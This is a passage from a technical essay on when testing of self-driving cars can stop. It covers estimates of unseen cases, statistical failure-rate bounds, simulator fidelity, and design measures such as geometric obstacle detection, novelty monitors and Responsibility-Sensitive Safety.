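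For safety, a kind should be narrow enough that the car responds the same way to every case in it. Böhme's argument about failures uses groups in which either every input exposes an error or none does. Verifiers cannot define such groups in advance, as the detector's failure on yellow clothing showed, but they can fix the list of kinds before collecting the data and calculate the missing mass at several levels of detail. A decision to stop deserves little trust if it holds only for the broadest kinds.

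### Repeated encounters and the wrong streets

Hauer's rule and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that samples are independent, but driving data often are not. A camera may record the same crawling child in dozens of successive images, and a car that takes the same street every morning will keep encountering the same dog.

Such repetition can reduce the estimated missing mass to zero. Suppose a car has 2,000 encounters, its software saves ten images of each, and 30 kinds of case occur in only one encounter each. If the verifiers count images, every kind appears at least ten times, so the estimated missing mass is zero. Counting encounters instead gives an estimate of 30 / 2,000, or 1.5 per cent.

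One remedy is to count the trips or days on which each kind appeared, ignoring repeats within a trip or day. Liyanage and colleagues treat fuzzing data this way, with periods of time as the units. If 30 kinds appeared on only one of 2,000 trips, the verifiers should expect about 0.015 new kinds per trip, or one every 67 trips. They can also repeat the calculation by day and by week, a check that was planned for fuzzing. If the estimated total number of kinds differs greatly between these calculations, the method may not suit the data.

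Careful counting cannot correct for driving in the wrong places. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data on flat land is unlikely to reveal the scenarios common in the mountains. Suppose the estimate of 0.15 per cent comes from recordings made only by day, while 5 per cent of the car's use will be at night. If one in ten night encounters is of an unlisted kind, the missing mass in use is

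0.95 × 0.0015 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0064

This is 0.64 per cent, more than four times the estimate. Verifiers could not detect the difference from the daytime recordings. They need to compare the routes, hours and seasons in the data with those in which the cars will operate, and repeat the comparison when the street changes.

### When testers go looking for failures

Random driving is a slow way to find rare failures, so testers also search for them in simulation. An adaptive search program runs a scenario and uses the result to choose what to change next. It might, for instance, move a child closer to a parked car. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) quotes Anthony Corso, executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, as saying that confidence grows the longer such programs run without finding a weakness.

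That confidence depends on how good the search program is. A search may find nothing because the car has no such weakness, but also because the simulator contains no crawling children or the program keeps trying small variations on the same scene. Böhme makes a similar point about ecology, where a net does not catch species smaller than its mesh. Estimates from fuzzing likewise hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

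Verifiers can check a search program by running it on an older version of the car's software with a known fault. If the program misses that fault, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist. If it finds the fault, verifiers have evidence that it can find faults of that sort, but it may still miss other sorts.

Finding a failure can also be uninformative. Corso says that for a car in a city "you can always find some pathological situation" that causes a crash. He distinguishes looking for any failure from looking for the most likely failures and from estimating how probable failures are. Of the nine available tools he and his colleagues reviewed, seven could only look for any failure, one could also look for the most likely failures, and another could estimate probabilities.

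Verifiers with several search programs have to decide which to run next. Bubeck and colleagues studied this problem for power grids, where operators may have over 100,000 possible faults to consider and only tens of minutes for simulations. Their method, Good-UCB, estimates the probability that each program's next attempt will find something new and relevant. It adds an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as that program makes more attempts, and runs the program with the highest total.

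This gives more attempts to programs that have found many cases only once, since they seem more likely to find new ones, and fewer to programs that keep finding the same cases. But Bubeck and colleagues assume that each program draws its cases independently from a fixed distribution, which an adaptive search does not do. And if none of the programs can produce a child in a cardboard box, all their estimates could fall to zero without anyone having tested that case. The estimates also concern what a program will find next, so they do not measure how often a car will meet the same cases on a street.

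### Stopping with generated scenes

The newest simulators use world models, generative systems that create a driving scene and change it in response to what the car does. They can produce rare scenes easily, but may not produce the scene the tester requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) gives the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night, which might yield a daytime scene with only vehicles. It distinguishes what the tester requested from what the simulator produced, and counts only the produced runs that are plausible and do not duplicate others.

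Under WM-Cov, testing of one driving system in one family of scenarios may stop when all of these conditions hold over a recent window of runs:

- The growth in valid coverage is below a tolerance ε_c.
- The number of newly found valid kinds of failure is below a tolerance ε_f.
- The uncertainty interval for the probability of failure is narrower than ε_p.
- The share of runs spoiled by faults of the simulator is below a set limit.
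- No required category still has a gap.

The user sets the tolerances, and their choice matters most when the window is short. For example, if each run has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a new kind of failure, 20 runs will reveal none about two thirds of the time.

Cui and colleagues tried the accounting in the DriveArena simulator with two driving networks, UniAD and VAD. They requested 360 runs under six descriptions, such as rain at dusk and night rain with an obstructed view. The simulator fully realised 304 of them (84 per cent) and partly realised the other 56.

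| Driving network | Length of run | Fully realised, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 5.0 seconds | 84 |
| UniAD | 7.5 seconds | 58 |
| VAD | 5.0 seconds | 90 |
| VAD | 7.5 seconds | 72 |

Most of the incomplete runs were long. In one group of 15 runs, UniAD produced no response, so those runs provide no evidence about how safely it drives. Another 80 requests on other routes produced 74 fully realised runs. Cui and colleagues do not use these figures to compare the two networks' safety, and did not check how realistic the images were.

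A count of dangerous events can be even more misleading than a count of requests. Of 1,219 events from another simulator, 690 (57 per cent) were faults of the simulation. A tester who accepted every event would have seen a long series of new failures that could not happen on a real street.

WM-Cov also relies on someone deciding whether a failure is new. In an audit of 141 cases, the original and reviewed labels agreed in only 41 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.281, far below the values above 0.8 that annotators reached when labelling pedestrians' ages. Most of the disagreement was about which failures were duplicates. A reviewer who calls more failures duplicates will find fewer new kinds and can stop sooner, like the verifier who merges rare kinds.

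In a demonstration on cases that Cui and colleagues had constructed, the rule allowed testing to stop after 66 runs. Selecting runs for coverage alone took 109 runs and included invalid ones. Cui and colleagues do not claim that meeting the rule establishes safety. If the 66 runs had been a random sample, a kind of failure that occurs in one run in 22 would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of never appearing. That calculation does not apply to these runs, because WM-Cov picked them for their risk, realism and variety.

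## Stopping when the failure rate is shown to be low

The missing mass measures danger only indirectly, because a car may handle an unseen kind of case well and fail on a familiar one. Verifiers can instead set a limit on the probability of failure per scenario. They draw test scenarios at random from the operational profile and stop once the results show, with a stated confidence, that the car's failure probability is below the limit. This method requires a very large number of scenarios but no list of the kinds of case.

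### Three million encounters without a failure

Suppose the limit is one failure in a million encounters. If a car fails with probability θ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, it gets through n of them without failing with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Verifiers who want 95 per cent confidence choose n so that a car exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. With C for the confidence, they need

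(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, or n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − θ)

For θ = 10⁻⁶ and C = 0.95, n is about 3.0 million. Hauer's rule used the same calculation, with an unseen type in place of a failure.

If the car fails during the test, the verifiers need more encounters to support the same claim. The last two columns below show how often a car whose failure rate is under the limit would pass.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Car with half the permitted rate passes | Car with a tenth of it passes |
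|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% | over 99% |

The shortest test costs the least, but it rejects more than three quarters of cars that are twice as safe as they need to be. The verifiers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for no failures but extend the test to 4.7 million encounters when they see one, a car exactly at the limit has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

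### What the average hides

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a child in costume. Three million encounters then include about 300 such children. If the car doesn't fail with any of them, the formula bounds its failure rate with costumed children at about 1 per cent, 10,000 times the overall limit. To lower that bound to one in a million by random driving, the verifiers would need 30 billion encounters.

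A car that failed with one costumed child in 100 could meet the limit over a year and still be dangerous on Halloween. If one encounter in ten that evening involved a costumed child, the car would fail once in 1,000 encounters.

Published crash rates show the same effect. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports on a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Koopman complains in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*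 (2026) that safety dashboards built on totals can serve as publicity and play down edge cases.

Setting a separate limit on the failure rate for each group would help, as would separate pass marks for children, but testers would need a few million encounters for each limit or would have to make a weaker claim.

### Reliability that no test can show

Testing can verify the limit in the example. If a car has 100 encounters an hour, three million encounters take 30,000 hours, which 100 cars driving nonstop could complete in under two weeks. Limits for catastrophic failures are much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement that airliners have fewer than one such failure per billion hours.

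In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to such a standard would take. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights runs for ten billion hours on average between failures. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

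Faster testing helps only systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight controllers and much camera software handle ten or more inputs a second. The tester also has to judge whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing the output.

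Testers also hoped to predict when the failure rate would be low enough by fitting a curve to its decline as programmers removed faults. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the probability of failure per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

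Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed first, leaving faults that are harder to find and less worth finding. In one command and control system, after 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

They also calculated what a person with no earlier opinion of a program should believe after testing it for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it survives a further time t is

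t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has not yet failed has an even chance of failing before it has run for as long again. If a car has passed three million encounters without a failure, a fleet of such cars with 10 million encounters a day would have only a 23 per cent chance of getting through its first day without one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the lowest failure rate testing can support depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They reject the conclusion some later writers drew from these results, that testing can never support a claim below a fixed figure such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. In their view, this shifts the doubt from the number of tests to the trustworthiness of the test equipment and the oracle.

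### How many miles

For cars, the best-known figures come from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the rates at which human drivers in the United States were involved in deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes in 2013, and asked how many miles an automated fleet would have to drive to support three different claims with 95 per cent confidence:

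| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below that of human drivers, if it is truly 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For the second row, the developer needs about (1.96 / δ)² failures to estimate a rate to within a fraction δ. That is 96 failures for 20 per cent, and at the human rate 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The distance in the third row gives the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the car and human drivers. If the car were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, that distance would be 215 billion miles.

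Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers cannot show that a car is safe by test driving alone, and called for other methods alongside it. The death rate for human drivers, which serves as the benchmark, also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

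Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to the size of the fleet. A hundred thousand cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The argument is good for cars already on sale, but the testing was supposed to inform the decision to release them, and a developer with 100,000 cars on the road has already made that decision.

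The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out that a car ten times safer than human drivers would need far fewer miles. If the developer allows one death in 435 million miles, such a car has a 92 per cent chance of passing. The post adds that early cars will not be that good.

Waymo says its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. This is close to the table's 275 million, but Waymo's cars drove those miles in service, not before release, and the table's figure assumes that nobody dies. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo still has too few miles to give a separate figure for fatal crashes.

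The published figures provide much less evidence about serious crashes than about injury crashes in general. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which means about 185 happened. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 14 per cent. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Clubic reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95 per cent, which leaves about three. A count of three is compatible with an expected number from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below the 58 or so expected of human drivers, but Waymo calculated that comparison itself, using police reports and a correction for unreported crashes.

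### Starting from an earlier belief

Before testing a car, verifiers already know something about it from its design, simulations and perhaps an earlier model. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. The verifiers first choose a prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and then update it with the results. But they can seldom justify a probability for every rate.

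Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that claims about safety are rarely certain, and that expert judgement will continue to play a part in them. In conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, verifiers state only the part of the prior that they can defend. They then consider every prior distribution that fits the statement, update each with the test results, and report the most pessimistic answer.

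Suppose they are willing to say, with probability φ, that the car fails at most once in ten million encounters. They want to be 95 per cent sure that it fails at most once in a million. The most pessimistic prior puts φ exactly at 10⁻⁷ and the rest just above 10⁻⁶, where a car breaks the limit but has the best chance of passing unnoticed. After n encounters without failure, the probability that the car meets the limit is at least

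φe^(−n/10⁷) / (φe^(−n/10⁷) + (1 − φ)e^(−n/10⁶))

| Belief before testing (φ) | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

A strong and justified belief saves most of the testing, while a weak one requires more tests than the plain calculation does. The form of the belief matters too. If the verifiers can say only that they are 90 per cent sure the car meets the one-in-a-million limit, no number of successful tests raises that figure, because the pessimistic prior can place cars that meet the limit and cars that miss it so close together that tests never distinguish them.

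φ still has to be justified. One source of evidence is the developer's record. If n earlier products all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next one will as (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten such products. This holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, and engineers have no convincing way to measure how similar software products are. They would also need to know that the earlier products met their targets. Strigini, in a message Jones quotes, says that confidence after a period of safe operation still depends heavily on how confident one could be beforehand.

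### Why full coverage gives no failure rate

Verifiers who have divided the operational design domain (ODD) into logical scenarios can put the failure rate back together from its parts. If θᵢ is the probability of failure within logical scenario i, and Opᵢ is the share of encounters that fall in it, Zhao and colleagues write

θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ

An example with three logical scenarios:

| Logical scenario | Share of encounters | Failure rate within it | Failures per million encounters |
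|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, by day | 0.9 | 1 in 10 million | 0.09 |
| Ordinary, by night | 0.099 | 1 in a million | 0.10 |
| Low, half-hidden shape at dusk | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 |

The total is about 1.2 failures per million, which exceeds the limit, and the dusk cases account for most of it. A coverage percentage includes neither of the quantities used to calculate this total.

Zhao and colleagues trace this point back to a 1990 paper by Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor on ordinary software, *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. Suppose that the verifiers draw one concrete scenario at random from each of the 4,800 combinations on the residential street list, giving 100 per cent coverage, and the car passes them all. If all the combinations are equally common in use, the result bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 1,600, no better than 4,800 random encounters would. If one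 combination makes up a fifth of all driving, the bound is much weaker, because the car could fail in 95 per cent of those cases and still have a 5 per cent chance of passing its single test there. The verifiers therefore cannot rule out an overall failure rate of 19 per cent.

Repeated trips on one motorway do not improve the estimate of the failure rate, because those miles are not drawn from the operational profile. Coverage tools do not solve this problem either. Mike Demler, an industry analyst quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, thought that developers using them are mainly "testing the test plan".

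### Random encounters or chosen scenarios

Testing can also make a car safer, since developers repair the faults it exposes. Testers usually assume that chosen, difficult scenarios find more faults than random driving. Zhao and colleagues adapted a model from software research to check this. They assume a single fault that causes failure with probability q per random encounter, and a repair that always works. After t random encounters, the expected failure rate is

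q(1 − q)ᵗ

because the fault survives only if no encounter exposes it. With chosen scenarios, the tester runs tᵢ tests in logical scenario i, each with probability dᵢ of exposing the fault, and the expected rate is

q × Π (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

If the fault is equally likely to appear in every logical scenario, chosen tests win only when they expose it more often than random driving does. If it lies within one logical scenario, the result depends on how common that scenario is on the road. Take 10,000 tests, 100 logical scenarios with 100 tests each, and a fault that affects one random encounter in 100,000:

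| Share of encounters in the faulty scenario | Random testing finds the fault | Chosen scenarios find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 5 | 10% | 0.5% |

Each scenario in this example receives 1 in 100 tests. If a scenario makes up a smaller share of random driving than that, the tester examines it more closely than random driving would. If its share is larger, the tester spends most of the effort on other scenarios. (In their closing sentence on the second case, Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower failure rate to chosen scenarios, but by their own inequality chosen scenarios have the higher one.) Testers could narrow the gap by giving common scenarios more tests, but this example splits the tests equally.

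The number of faults found is also a poor measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share at about a third for "some large systems". Repairing many such faults would hardly change how often the system fails, and the same is true of Koopman's rare surprises.

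### Drawing dangerous cases on purpose

Random testing wastes most of its runs on encounters in which nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling lets verifiers choose dangerous cases more often and correct for it afterwards. They draw concrete scenarios from a distribution q(x) of their own, in place of the operational profile Op(x), and count each failure by the ratio of the two:

estimated θ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) · Op(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

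As before, I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car fails in run i and 0 if it does not. If the verifiers sample a case a thousand times as often as it occurs on the street, a failure in that case has a weight of 1/1000.

The dusk cases in the table above cause one failure per million encounters. Estimating that rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 failures, which would take about 96 million random runs. If every run is a dusk case, about 96,000 runs are enough.

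The thousandfold saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the verifiers give only 1 per cent of the 96,000 runs, or 960, to encounters where they don't expect failures. If the car fails once in a million of those encounters, the 960 runs have about one chance in 1,000 of including a failure. But if one turns up, it counts as nearly 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate jumps from one in a million to about one in 1,000. Few or no failures in the results can therefore mean that the verifiers sampled the wrong places.

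Other rare-event simulation methods approach a failure in stages. The verifiers might score each run by how close the car came to the child. They keep the closest tenth of 1,000 runs, start new runs from the points those runs reached, and repeat. If it takes six stages to reach a collision, the probability of a collision is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In ideal conditions, these 6,000 runs estimate that probability about as precisely as 18 million random runs would.

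Ideal conditions are hard to find in perception. The method relies on near misses leading gradually to collisions, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that a small change in software's input can cause a sudden change in its output. A car that labels a crawling child correctly may brake in time in every run, then fail to brake when the child's jacket is slightly darker, with no sign of the change in the earlier scores.

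### Does the simulator fail as the road does?

Millions of runs are practical only in simulation, and the result is useful only if the car fails about as often in simulation as on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a test of this called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if, with confidence above 1 − α, the failure rate estimated in simulation is within ε of the rate estimated on the road.

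In their worked example, with invented numbers, a failure is a near miss, ε is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95 per cent:

| Runs | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the estimates agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on the road | 17 | 3.4% | |
| 2,000 simulated | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 simulated | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000 on an improved simulator | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

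Once the improved simulator has passed, the tester runs it 50,000 times and finds 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83 per cent with a 95 per cent interval from 2.69 to 2.98 per cent. This interval is for the failure rate in the simulator. For the road, the tester still has 17 near misses in 500 encounters, and the same method gives an interval from about 1.8 to 5.0 per cent. More simulation cannot narrow the road interval without separate evidence that the simulator is faithful.

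The method is weakest when failures are rare, which is when it is most needed for safety. If a car fails once in a million encounters, 500 road tests will almost certainly show no failures, and the results would perfectly match those from a simulator in which the car never fails. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the failure rates on the road and in simulation can match even when the failures differ. For example, a car might miss crawling children on the street and brake for harmless shadows in the simulator. They regard failures that occur only in simulation as tolerable and hazards that the simulator misses as catastrophic, and suggest that a better measure would treat the two differently. They leave to future work a Bayesian version that could handle rare failures and include evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics.

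### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat encounters as independent. Suppose a simulator makes three million encounters by varying 30,000 recordings a hundred times each, and the car responds identically to all the variants of a recording. The verifiers then have only 30,000 independent results, which support a limit of one failure in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than the one they meant to show. In practice, the car's responses to the variants will differ somewhat, so the effective number of independent results lies between 30,000 and three million. The verifiers can estimate it roughly by checking how often the car passes one variant of a recording and fails another.

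The operational profile also has to stay the same. If winter triples the share of dusk encounters in the earlier table, the failure rate rises from about 1.2 to 3.2 per million, even though the car has not changed. Verifiers who kept a separate failure rate for each logical scenario can recalculate the total without new tests, provided those rates still hold. Zhao and colleagues list tracking a changing profile as an open problem.

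Software changes are more disruptive, because the count of failure-free encounters starts again with each new version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be another long run without failure. The earlier results can still inform the verifiers' initial belief in the new test. Strigini says that he and his colleagues have since extended their reasoning to changes in the car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove. He grants that the assumption of an unchanging car on unchanging roads is normally false, but defends the calculation as a best case, because a safety claim that fails even under that assumption is certainly too optimistic.

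Errors by the test oracle can make any result look better than it is. Judging three million encounters at one minute each would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, so in practice software has to do most of the judging. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the verifiers can compensate by running six million encounters. But running more encounters does not help when the oracle makes the same error as the car. If annotators looking at dim footage also mistake the crawling child for a dog, the car passes every such encounter.

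## Designing the system so that fewer cases matter

A tester needs separate cases for a crawling child and a dog only if the car treats them differently. If the car brakes the same way for a child, a dog, and a cardboard box, the tester can drop many combinations from the list of cases. Designers can remove distinctions between kinds of objects from the part of the car that prevents collisions, even if the rest of the software still uses them.

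### Braking for anything solid

*CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for writing specifications with the help of simulators, splits the rule against running over pedestrians into two parts: the car detects every pedestrian, and it avoids every pedestrian it detects. The first part requires a description of every possible image of a pedestrian, which nobody has. If designers replace "pedestrian" with "solid object above a certain height", the first part becomes a statement about geometry that verifiers can try to prove.

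*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this for a lidar detector that contains no neural network. It first shows that a car can avoid collisions without classifying objects. The car succeeds if it reaches its destination while staying out of the combined area that objects occupy, so it needs to know which ground is occupied but not by what. Classifying objects can even do harm. In a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software kept changing its uncertain classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

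The lidar has 64 laser beams stacked vertically. In each direction, the software starts with the lowest beam and calculates the slope from each measured point to the next. The slope is 0 degrees on flat ground and 90 degrees on an upright surface. The software marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

If two beams hit an upright object, this method cannot miss it. The slope goes from 0 degrees on the ground to some angle a at the first point on the object, then to 90 degrees at the second. The two changes in slope, a and 90 − a, add up to 90 degrees, so at least one of them is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. If the 64 beams were spread evenly over their 20 degrees, they would be about 7 centimetres apart at 12 metres, so two of them would hit anything at least 14 centimetres tall. For the real sensor, Bansal and colleagues calculated that the minimum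 detectable height stayed below 50 centimetres out to 75 metres.

The proof depends on three conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid returns a signal. Rain, fog, smoke and dust can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The object is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 3 centimetres at 12 metres and 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam hits the ground in front of the object. Within 6.7 metres of the sensor none does, so the car needs other sensors there.

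Bansal and colleagues also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's published driving data. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, a program counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that the detector had missed none. They attributed 153 cases to inaccurate labels and ten to the detector splitting one vehicle into two boxes. If the 7,565 trials had been independent, zero misses would put the miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 with 95 per cent confidence. They were not, because the same objects appear in successive frames, and the researchers were also judging their own detector. The geometric proof is stronger evidence where its conditions hold.

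The detector does not help predict what an object will do. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car at 40 km/h takes 1.9 seconds to stop, and a child running at 3 metres per second covers 5.7 metres in that time. A car that cannot distinguish a child from a dustbin would have to slow down for every object within 5.7 metres of its path. At 20 km/h the distance is still 3.3 metres, which includes most of the pavement on a residential street. Measured movement helps with objects that are already moving, but it does not distinguish a dustbin from a child who is standing still and may start to run.

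A car that brakes for every solid object will also brake for empty boxes, and a driver behind it may not stop in time. Bansal and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for their detector and leave reducing false alarms to later work.

### Keeping out of hard conditions

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) removes cases by keeping the car away from them. A car that stays parked in fog does not need a detector that works in fog. A lower speed limit has a similar effect, and Bansal and colleagues suggest deriving it from the detector's bounds. If the detector is guaranteed to find a 10-centimetre obstacle from 20 metres away, the car can stop in time from 53 km/h. If the guarantee holds only from 10 metres, the limit drops to 36 km/h.

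Excluding a small part of the ODD can remove much of the risk. In the earlier example with 1.2 failures per million encounters, low shapes at dusk accounted for 1.0 of them. Keeping the car off the road at dusk would leave about 0.2.

But a boundary of this kind cannot rule out meeting children or dogs in a town. The car also has to detect when conditions change, because fog can form during a journey. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes monitoring during operation as critical for this reason, and recommends monitoring the sensors, the surroundings and the network's outputs. A car caught in fog must then find somewhere to stop, perhaps with remote assistance, while still in the conditions its designers meant to avoid.

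### Noticing the unfamiliar

Designers can exclude conditions they have thought of, such as fog. For things they did not think of, a car can carry a novelty detector, which scores how far an input differs from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the car slows down or stops. Without a detector, a network with a fixed set of labels has to give one of them to everything. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a network that labelled an armchair on the road as part of the road.

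Some novelty detectors use only networks trained on familiar things, for instance checking whether several of them disagree. Others also learn from examples of unfamiliar things, so their developers again face an endless list of things to include. A common source of examples is the lidar points that labellers left out of the known classes, but these mostly show a few repeated objects, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. A detector that learned only from them scored 2 out of 100 for average precision on other road hazards. Li, Xiang and their colleagues instead raised random patches of road in recorded scans into smooth lumps that belong to no class. With this and other changes, the score rose to 74.

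They then tested the method on 51 drives past hazards such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. The first column of figures shows false alarms at a threshold low enough to flag 95 per cent of unfamiliar points.

| How the detector recognises novelty | Normal points flagged | Unfamiliar objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Several networks disagree | 58.1% | 16.8% |
| No known label scores highly | 81.5% | 26.1% |
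| Training on unlabelled points | 78.6% | 17.6% |
| The 2026 method | 3.3% | 25.6% |

The false alarm rate is much lower, but 3.3 per cent is still high. In a scan of 100,000 points, 100 of them on a bucket, the detector would flag 95 points on the bucket and about 3,300 elsewhere. When software grouped the flagged points into objects, it found only about a quarter of the unfamiliar objects, compared with half on the data the researchers used during development. In this type of score, an object usually counts as found only if the detected outline closely matches the true one, so some of the "missed" objects may have been flagged but with the wrong shape.

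Suppose the missing mass is 0.15 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the car detects a quarter of the unlisted cases. The share of encounters that are both unlisted and undetected falls only to 0.11 per cent.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more. If a monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check in 10,000, the car brakes needlessly about every 17 minutes. Limiting false alarms to one every 100 hours would require a rate of one in 3.6 million checks.

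A similar trade-off arises when the monitor tracks how other road users move. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats a rise in the car's prediction errors as a sign that something unfamiliar has begun. The user sets the average time between false alarms, and a longer time usually delays detection.

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some dangerous errors. A car trained on many examples of both crawling children and dogs can still mistake one for the other, though neither is unfamiliar.

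### A small controller with the last word

Current methods cannot prove that a large network always plans a safe path, but a short program can check each path the network proposes. Bansal and colleagues cite the Simplex architecture, in which a complex, unverified system normally runs the machine and a simple, verified one takes over in dangerous conditions. For a car, the checker can calculate the area each nearby object could reach in the next few seconds. If the proposed path crosses one of those areas, the checker rejects it and the car brakes.

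Verifiers can then concentrate on the checker and the braking, and developers can retrain the planning network without redoing all the safety work. One objection is that a checker strict enough to guarantee safety would barely let the car move, while a looser one would guarantee little. Whether this is true depends on the assumptions built into the checker about how other people will move. On an empty road, the checker may only have to limit speed, but beside a row of parked cars, how much it restricts the car depends almost entirely on those assumptions.

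The checker also depends on perception. If it uses the same object list as the planner, both will miss a child who isn't on it. Giving the checker its own detector helps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the standard calculation: if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two detectors that each miss one object in 1,000 would then both miss one in a million. But suppose one object in 100,000 is completely hidden behind a parked car. Both detectors miss all of those objects, so the joint miss rate is at least ten times the calculated rate.

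### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proves

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the best-known rules for such a checker, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye and described them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They aim to prove that the automated car will never *cause* an accident. They consider it impossible to guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape a neighbour who swerves into it.

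The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Let the rear car drive at speed v and the front car at speed u. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the furthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car can stop.

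The proof is by induction. The distance is safe at the start. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car responds as the rule requires, and by the definition of d, the car stops or regains a safe distance before it can hit anything. The situation is then safe again, and the same argument applies. The proof therefore covers every sequence of accelerating and braking within the limits, which no list of scenarios could do.

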